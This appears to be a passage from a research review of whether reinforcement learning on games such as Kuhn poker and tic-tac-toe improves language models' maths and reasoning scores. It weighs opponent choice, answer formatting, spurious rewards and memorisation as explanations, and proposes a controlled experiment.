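Zeng and colleagues applied RLVE to a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU hours of reinforcement learning. Its average score on six tests of mathematics, programming and logic rose by 3.4 points in about 1,100 GPU hours, while continuing the original training for 3,600 GPU hours added only 0.5 points. On another model, RLVE beat training on DeepMath-103K, a large set of mathematics problems, by about 2 points, though the two scored similarly on AIME. Part of RLVE's gain in mathematics comes from direct practice, because some of its generators ask for integrals or the minimum of a polynomial.

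An opponent is therefore not necessary for transfer, or for keeping the training difficult. Self-play could still add something, because an opponent that learns can exploit a player's weaknesses, which a difficulty setting can't do. The sizes of the gains don't show whether it does, because SPIRAL's 10.5 points came from a base model with much to learn about writing out its reasoning, RLVE's 3.4 from a model with very little left to gain from ordinary training, and ViGaL's from questions with pictures. None of these studies trained the same model on the same game with and without an opponent.

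## How much depends on the opponent, the output format and the starting model

SPIRAL comes closer than the puzzle studies to isolating the effect of an opponent. Liu and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on Kuhn poker for 400 steps with the same settings and changed only the opponent.

### One game, four opponents

One copy of the model played against itself, another against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, and a third against Mistral-Small-3, an open model that the researchers chose as a weaker opponent. A fourth played a program that picks legal moves at random, and its training collapsed. The table gives the other three copies' averages on the eight tests, from both versions of the paper.

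| Opponent in poker training | Average, first version | Average, later version |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 33.1 | 34.0 |
| Mistral-Small-3 | 32.8 | 29.6 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite | 37.6 | 33.4 |
| Itself | 41.4 | 43.4 |

In the later version, the averages for the three opponents differ by up to 13.8 points, about four times the 3.4-point gap between the best and worst single games. The choice of opponent therefore mattered far more than the choice of game.

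Liu and colleagues explain this by saying that a fixed opponent's weaknesses don't change, so a model can learn to exploit them without reasoning much. If the opponent always folds a queen to a bet, for example, a player with a jack does better by betting every time. In self-play this rule stops working, because the opponent learns to call.

They support this account with win rates. The model trained against Gemini won 0% of its games at step 16, 37.5% at step 128 and 62.5% at step 384. The self-play model won between 50.9% and 52.3% of its games against its own version from 16 steps earlier. They take this as confirmation that the opponent keeps up, but any model will win about half its games against a nearly identical copy, whether or not it is still improving. The Gemini figures are all multiples of 12.5%, so they could come from as few as eight games each.

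Another possible explanation is that this run had less useful training, since the model's win rate was 0% at step 16. A model that loses every game gets the same result every time, so training has no better and worse results to compare. Under role-conditioned advantage estimation (RAE), the expected result after 60 straight losses is about −0.95, so the advantage of the next loss is only about −0.05. Liu and colleagues say that the model learned little in this run before step 128. The run therefore had perhaps two thirds as much useful training as the self-play run, where one side wins nearly every game from the start.

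They give a similar reason, the "curse of turns", for the collapse against random play. The random program never makes an illegal move, so the model can win only if all its replies are legal. If half its replies are legal and a match takes six of them, it completes one match in 64 without an illegal move. Gemini and Mistral sometimes make illegal moves, which gives the model a few early wins. The collapse against the random program is therefore weak evidence about easy opponents in general. A few hundred examples of correctly formatted moves might have been enough to prevent it.

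Training against a fixed opponent may work worst when the model has not yet learned the output format. MARSHAL's starting model could already follow instructions, and training it against a search program at tic-tac-toe led to better results on the reasoning tests than self-play did, but training it against an equilibrium player at poker did not.

The size of SPIRAL's opponent effect is uncertain too. In the first version of the paper, training against Gemini raised the average by 4.5 points, more than half of self-play's gain. In the later version it lowered the average by 0.6. The scores on individual tests in the first version show where self-play had its advantage:

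| Opponent | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 65.8 | 33.3 | 24.3 | 30.6 | 47.2 |
| Mistral-Small-3 | 64.0 | 29.8 | 26.1 | 35.6 | 43.6 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite | 69.2 | 33.8 | 33.8 | 35.3 | 55.5 |
| Itself | 76.4 | 38.4 | 42.4 | 37.0 | 56.5 |

On MMLU-Pro, the largest test, the model trained against Gemini scored within a point of the self-play model. The self-play model scored 5 to 9 points higher on the three mathematics tests. An adapting opponent may therefore matter for long mathematical solutions but hardly at all for multiple-choice questions, though each row comes from one run.

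Kuhn poker would allow a more direct test of the exploitation account. The game is small enough for a program to compute the best reply to any strategy and how many chips per hand that reply would win. A model that has only learned Gemini's weaknesses should lose heavily to a player using the best reply to its strategy, and the self-play model should lose much less.

### Learning to make a legal move

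At the start of self-play, SPIRAL's games lasted 1.69 moves on average. Even the shortest legal hand of Kuhn poker takes two moves, and tic-tac-toe takes at least five, so at least 31% of the games must have ended on the first move, presumably because it was illegal. Having the first chance to make an illegal move would also explain why the first player won only 42.7% of games at that stage, despite the advantage of moving first. At tic-tac-toe, the untrained model did worse than random play.

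Early self-play mostly teaches the model to give usable replies, because an illegal move loses the game. The model learns to keep its reasoning in the section set aside for it, finish within the length limit, and put one clear move where the game program reads it.

A mathematics test requires the same routine. If $f$ is the share of replies that contain a readable answer and $a$ is the share of those answers that are correct, the score is

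$$s = f \times a$$

If $a$ stays at 80%, raising $f$ from 82% to 95.5% would lift the score from about 66% to 76%. That increase equals poker's whole gain on MATH500, and it would not require the model to solve any problem that it couldn't solve before.

The starting model's score depends on how it is tested. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Base, SPIRAL's starting model, with a prompt that asked for a boxed answer and a limit of 8,192 tokens. It scored 71.1% on MATH500, compared with 65.8% in SPIRAL. Because the model is the same, the 5.3-point difference must come from the prompt, the length limit, the grading or another part of the test. The difference is half the 10.6-point gain from training on poker, although the poker-trained model might also score higher under the same conditions.

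Missing answers can't explain much on AIME. The untrained model scored 10%, and about 12% of its replies had no final answer. If it had finished those replies and got them right as often as the others, it would have scored about 11.4%.

The multiple-choice tests are more exposed to this problem. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, October 2026) used two methods to score stored answers from models that other groups had trained on mathematics and from their starting models. The first method used programs from public code, most of which look for the answer inside a box. The second accepted an answer stated anywhere in the reply. In one example, the starting model writes that the correct answer is B and the trained model writes B in a box, but only the trained model gets the mark under the first method.

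Four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models showed an average gain of 22.5 points on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics when scored with the public programs, and 4.0 points when scored with the more tolerant program. A change in answer format therefore accounted for 82% of the original gain. It still accounted for 79% when the prompt asked for a boxed answer. For a 32-billion-parameter pair trained by another method, the share was close to zero because the starting model already boxed its answers when asked.

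SPIRAL is open to the same effect because its players have to box their moves. Self-play on any of its games therefore trains the model to write a short answer in the place test programs usually check. If Lyu's 82% applied to poker's gain on MMLU-Pro, less than 2 of the 9 or 10 points would remain. It probably doesn't apply in full, since Liu and colleagues gave the starting model worked examples of how to answer. They could easily settle this by rescoring the answers they already have.

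The format matters less for models that have learned to follow instructions. *R³L* (2026) compared boxed answers with answers between tags for four such models and found differences of under 2 points on most tests. The exception was school arithmetic, where two Qwen2.5 models scored about 7 points lower with tags. Qwen3-4B, which MARSHAL started from, did better with tags on several tests.

### What reinforcement learning changes in this model

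Learning to reason before answering involves more than learning to box the answer, but it may still take only a small change. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics, which raised its score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The trained model nearly always began with the word "Alright". When they forced the untrained model to begin with that word, and changed nothing else, this raised its score to 13.2%, achieving 35% of the full gain.

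They also generated solutions with both models together. They used the untrained model's preferred next token unless the trained model preferred a different one, in which case they used the trained model's. These substitutions occurred at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain. They also nearly doubled the average solution length, from 3,248 tokens to 6,217.

If a one-word opening and a few later decisions can improve results this much, two quite different games could easily teach the same opening and decisions. However, Zhang and colleagues trained on mathematics, and nobody has yet repeated their experiment with a model trained on games. Repeating it with SPIRAL's tic-tac-toe and poker models would show whether both differ from the starting model at the same points.

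### Gains from rewards that carry no information

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, raised a more serious doubt about where such gains come from. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an older Qwen model specialised in mathematics, on mathematics problems with increasingly useless rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH500 before this training.

| What training rewarded | Gain on MATH500 |
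|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (a coin flip) | +21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | +13.8 |

Rewarding answers at random improved scores nearly three quarters as much as rewarding correct answers. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model, the useless rewards did much worse, changing scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. They also mostly failed to improve models from other families, such as Llama and OLMo.

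Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to the model's habit of writing Python code in its solutions, even though it couldn't run the code. Before training, 65% of its solutions included code. Those solutions were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for solutions without code. Training raised the share with code to about 90% or more, even when the rewards were useless.

In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues explain how random rewards can reinforce what a model already tends to do. Their learning method stops pushing a token's probability once it has moved by a set proportion, commonly a fifth. A token with a probability of 90% can't rise by a fifth, because that would take it above 100%, so the limit only restricts how far it can fall. Although random rewards push probabilities up and down equally often, the limit therefore makes common choices more common overall.

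Others have questioned the gains themselves. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, and it completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time. It never did so on a newer set of problems. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards helped. Wu and colleagues conclude that useless rewards had prompted the model to recall answers it had seen before, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports changes inside the model that fit this account. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found that random rewards mainly change how varied the model's replies are. It judged its own training data to be free of answers the model had already seen, but Wu and colleagues' objection concerns the test problems.

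The reported starting scores may also have been too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared seven reinforcement learning papers, including this one, with official or standardised results and found that most had understated the starting model's score. Some starting models, when tested properly, scored higher than their trained versions. In Shao and colleagues' follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score by 19.4 points without any training.

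SPIRAL also relies mostly on Qwen models. It limits updates in the same way, with the limit set at 0.2, and trains on each batch twice, so a similar bias could arise. Liu and colleagues note that training on games can't leak test problems, but Qwen3 may have seen some of them before that training. The pattern of gains is somewhat reassuring, because SPIRAL's poker-trained model improved most on Minerva, by 18 points, and Wu and colleagues found almost no sign that Qwen2.5 had memorised Minerva.

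Liu and colleagues use the results from fixed opponents to answer the spurious-rewards objection. If any reward could bring out what Qwen3 already knows, training against Gemini or Mistral should have done so too, because the game, format and starting model were the same. This is a fair argument against the simplest form of the objection, but it is weaker against the version that matters for comparing games, in which the model needs steady practice at reasoning and answering but not at any particular skill. A model that loses every game gets no such practice, whereas rewards assigned by coin flip go to half of all replies from the first step.

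The missing control is self-play with the winner chosen at random. Xie and colleagues came closest in their Snake experiment, where rewarding random moves removed nearly all the benefit. This result suggests that correct rewards do matter in games, but the experiment used a different model and had no opponent.

### When the written reasoning disappears

In another SPIRAL experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the game, opponent and format the same but removed RAE, so the model trained on the plain result of each game. After about 200 steps, its reasoning had shrunk from about 3,500 characters to almost nothing, and a typical reply had an empty reasoning section followed by a boxed bet. Its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%, and its general reasoning score from 44% to 40%.

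This is good evidence that the games teach more than how to box an answer. The collapsed model could still box a move but had become much worse at mathematics. GameSmith's training on moves without reasoning did similar harm. The smaller drop in general reasoning makes sense, because a model can often answer a multiple-choice question from memory and sometimes guess correctly.

It also confirms that a model can play poker using a few remembered rules, without the reasoning that seems to help with mathematics. Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to noisy updates that push the model towards short replies. The method of assigning credit therefore determines whether a game is useful, and a ranking of games under one method might not hold under another.

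The collapse may also depend on the starting model. Removing RAE in effect gives both players the same expected result of zero. MARSHAL's models did slightly better on the reasoning tests after much the same change, but their starting model had already been trained extensively on reasoning before any training on games.

### Different starting models

For the later version of SPIRAL, Liu and colleagues trained five models on the games:

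| Starting model | Gain in average over eight tests |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | +10.5 |
| A second Qwen3 base model | +10.1 |
| Octothinker, a Llama model with extra training on mathematics | +8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which imitates a strong reasoning model | +1.4 |

The same games produced gains that differed by more than 9 points across starting models, so the starting model, like the opponent, matters more than the game. The three base models gained most. They had been trained on plenty of mathematics but had little practice writing complete, readable solutions. The distilled model already wrote long solutions and started with an average near 60%, so it had less room to improve.

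The result for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is harder to interpret because, unlike the base models, the model can already follow instructions, and it has also had less training on mathematics than Qwen3 or Octothinker. Training the plain Llama base model in the same way would separate the two effects. If that model also gained about 2 points, the gains from the games would seem to depend on mathematical material learned earlier.

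The distilled model's small gain may be the best evidence that games add something beyond format. In the first version, where its average rose by 2.0, its MMLU-Pro score rose from 57.1 to 58.9. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so the gain is unlikely to be luck, and the model had presumably already learned to state its answers clearly by imitating a strong reasoner. The 1.8 points are also close to what would remain of poker's MMLU-Pro gain after Lyu's 82% reduction, though this may be a coincidence. Some of the 1.8 points could come from finishing more replies within the length limit.

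In GameSmith, Li and colleagues tried SPIRAL's three games on four models. The last column is for models trained to imitate Qwen3-32B's solutions to non-game problems instead of playing the games.

| Starting model | Before | After imitation, SPIRAL's games | Then self-play with RAE | After imitation, non-game problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 68.4 | 68.8 | 67.2 |
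| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 61.8 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 43.1 | 42.7 | 42.9 | 53.7 |

Mistral-Nemo gained nothing overall from SPIRAL's games, improving by 6.5 points in logic but losing 3.8 in mathematics and 5.7 in knowledge. It was able to learn from Qwen3-32B, since non-game problems raised its average by 10.6 points. GLM-4-9B, like Mistral-Nemo, had already been trained to follow instructions, but it gained 8.4 points from imitating games, so instruction training doesn't rule out a large gain.

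Nearly all the evidence about individual games comes from Qwen models. SPIRAL, Stratagem and MARSHAL each compared single games on one starting model, always a version of Qwen3-4B. The games could well rank differently on Llama or Mistral, where the total gain is sometimes smaller than the differences between games on Qwen.

### Games compared with mathematics

Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base directly on mathematics problems, and tried both kinds of training one after the other.

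| Training | Average | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | |
| SPIRAL's three games | 44.5 | +10.5 |
| Mathematics | 46.0 | +12.0 |
| Games, then mathematics | 46.5 | +12.5 |
| Mathematics, then games | 47.9 | +13.9 |

Training on games raised scores by 10.5 points, seven eighths of the 12.0-point gain from mathematics, even though six of the eight tests are mathematics tests. The two seem to teach much of the same thing, since mathematics added only 2.0 points after games, and games added only 1.9 after mathematics. If they taught separate things, their gains should roughly add up, to about 22 points.

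More than four fifths of the gain from games therefore seems to come from skills that models also learn from mathematics problems. These would include writing out a long solution, checking it and stating the answer, but not bluffing or reading an opponent. Games may add less after mathematics training partly because a model that has already improved has fewer easy problems left to solve. The 1.9 points they do add could be a separate contribution, but a gain that small might disappear in a repeated run.

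Better training on mathematics might also widen the gap. Zhang and colleagues' model scored 84.4% on MATH500 after training on mathematics, 8 points above SPIRAL's poker model, though they allowed 8,192 tokens per answer and used a different prompt.

### A test that changes only the payoff

To isolate the effect of the type of game, researchers would have to hold constant everything that has mattered more than the game so far. They couldn't use Kuhn poker, because the two players' gains and losses always sum to zero. If each player were rewarded with that total, the reward would be zero in every hand and the model would learn nothing. They would need a game whose total depends on how well the players play, such as Deal or No Deal or one of GameSmith's trading games. The trading games are easier to control because their players can't drift into longer or shorter conversations.

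Every copy of the model should start from the same checkpoint, taken after a short warm-up that teaches legal moves in the required format. Researchers would measure gains from that checkpoint so that learning the format doesn't count as transfer. Three sets of copies would then train by self-play, one each under Liao and colleagues' cooperative, mixed-motive and strictly competitive payoffs. All three sets would use the same prompts, length limit, number of moves and method of assigning credit. Dividing the advantages in each run by their typical size would keep the updates comparable.

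Two more sets of copies would serve as controls, one rewarded for every game completed legally and the other rewarded by coin flip, as in Shao and colleagues' experiment.

The number of runs depends on how much luck affects them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $\delta$ points between two payoffs, when runs of the same kind have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, each payoff needs about

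$$n = \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs. For a difference of 2 points, that is four runs if $\sigma$ is 1 and nine if it is 1.5. Five sets of four runs, at SPIRAL's cost of about 200 GPU hours each, would take 4,000 hours. Repeating everything on a second family of models would double that. OLMo would be a good choice, because its training data are public and researchers can search them for the test problems.

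In testing, every model, including the warmed-up starting model, should get the same prompt, and a second scoring program should accept answers that aren't boxed. The tests should also use several years of contest problems instead of the single AIME and AMC exams.

If the three payoffs then produced scores within a point of one another and well above both controls, learning to play well would matter but competition would not. If the coin-flip copies did as well as the rest, even learning to play well would be unnecessary. If one payoff clearly did best, and did so again on the second family, that would be the first solid evidence that the type of game matters.
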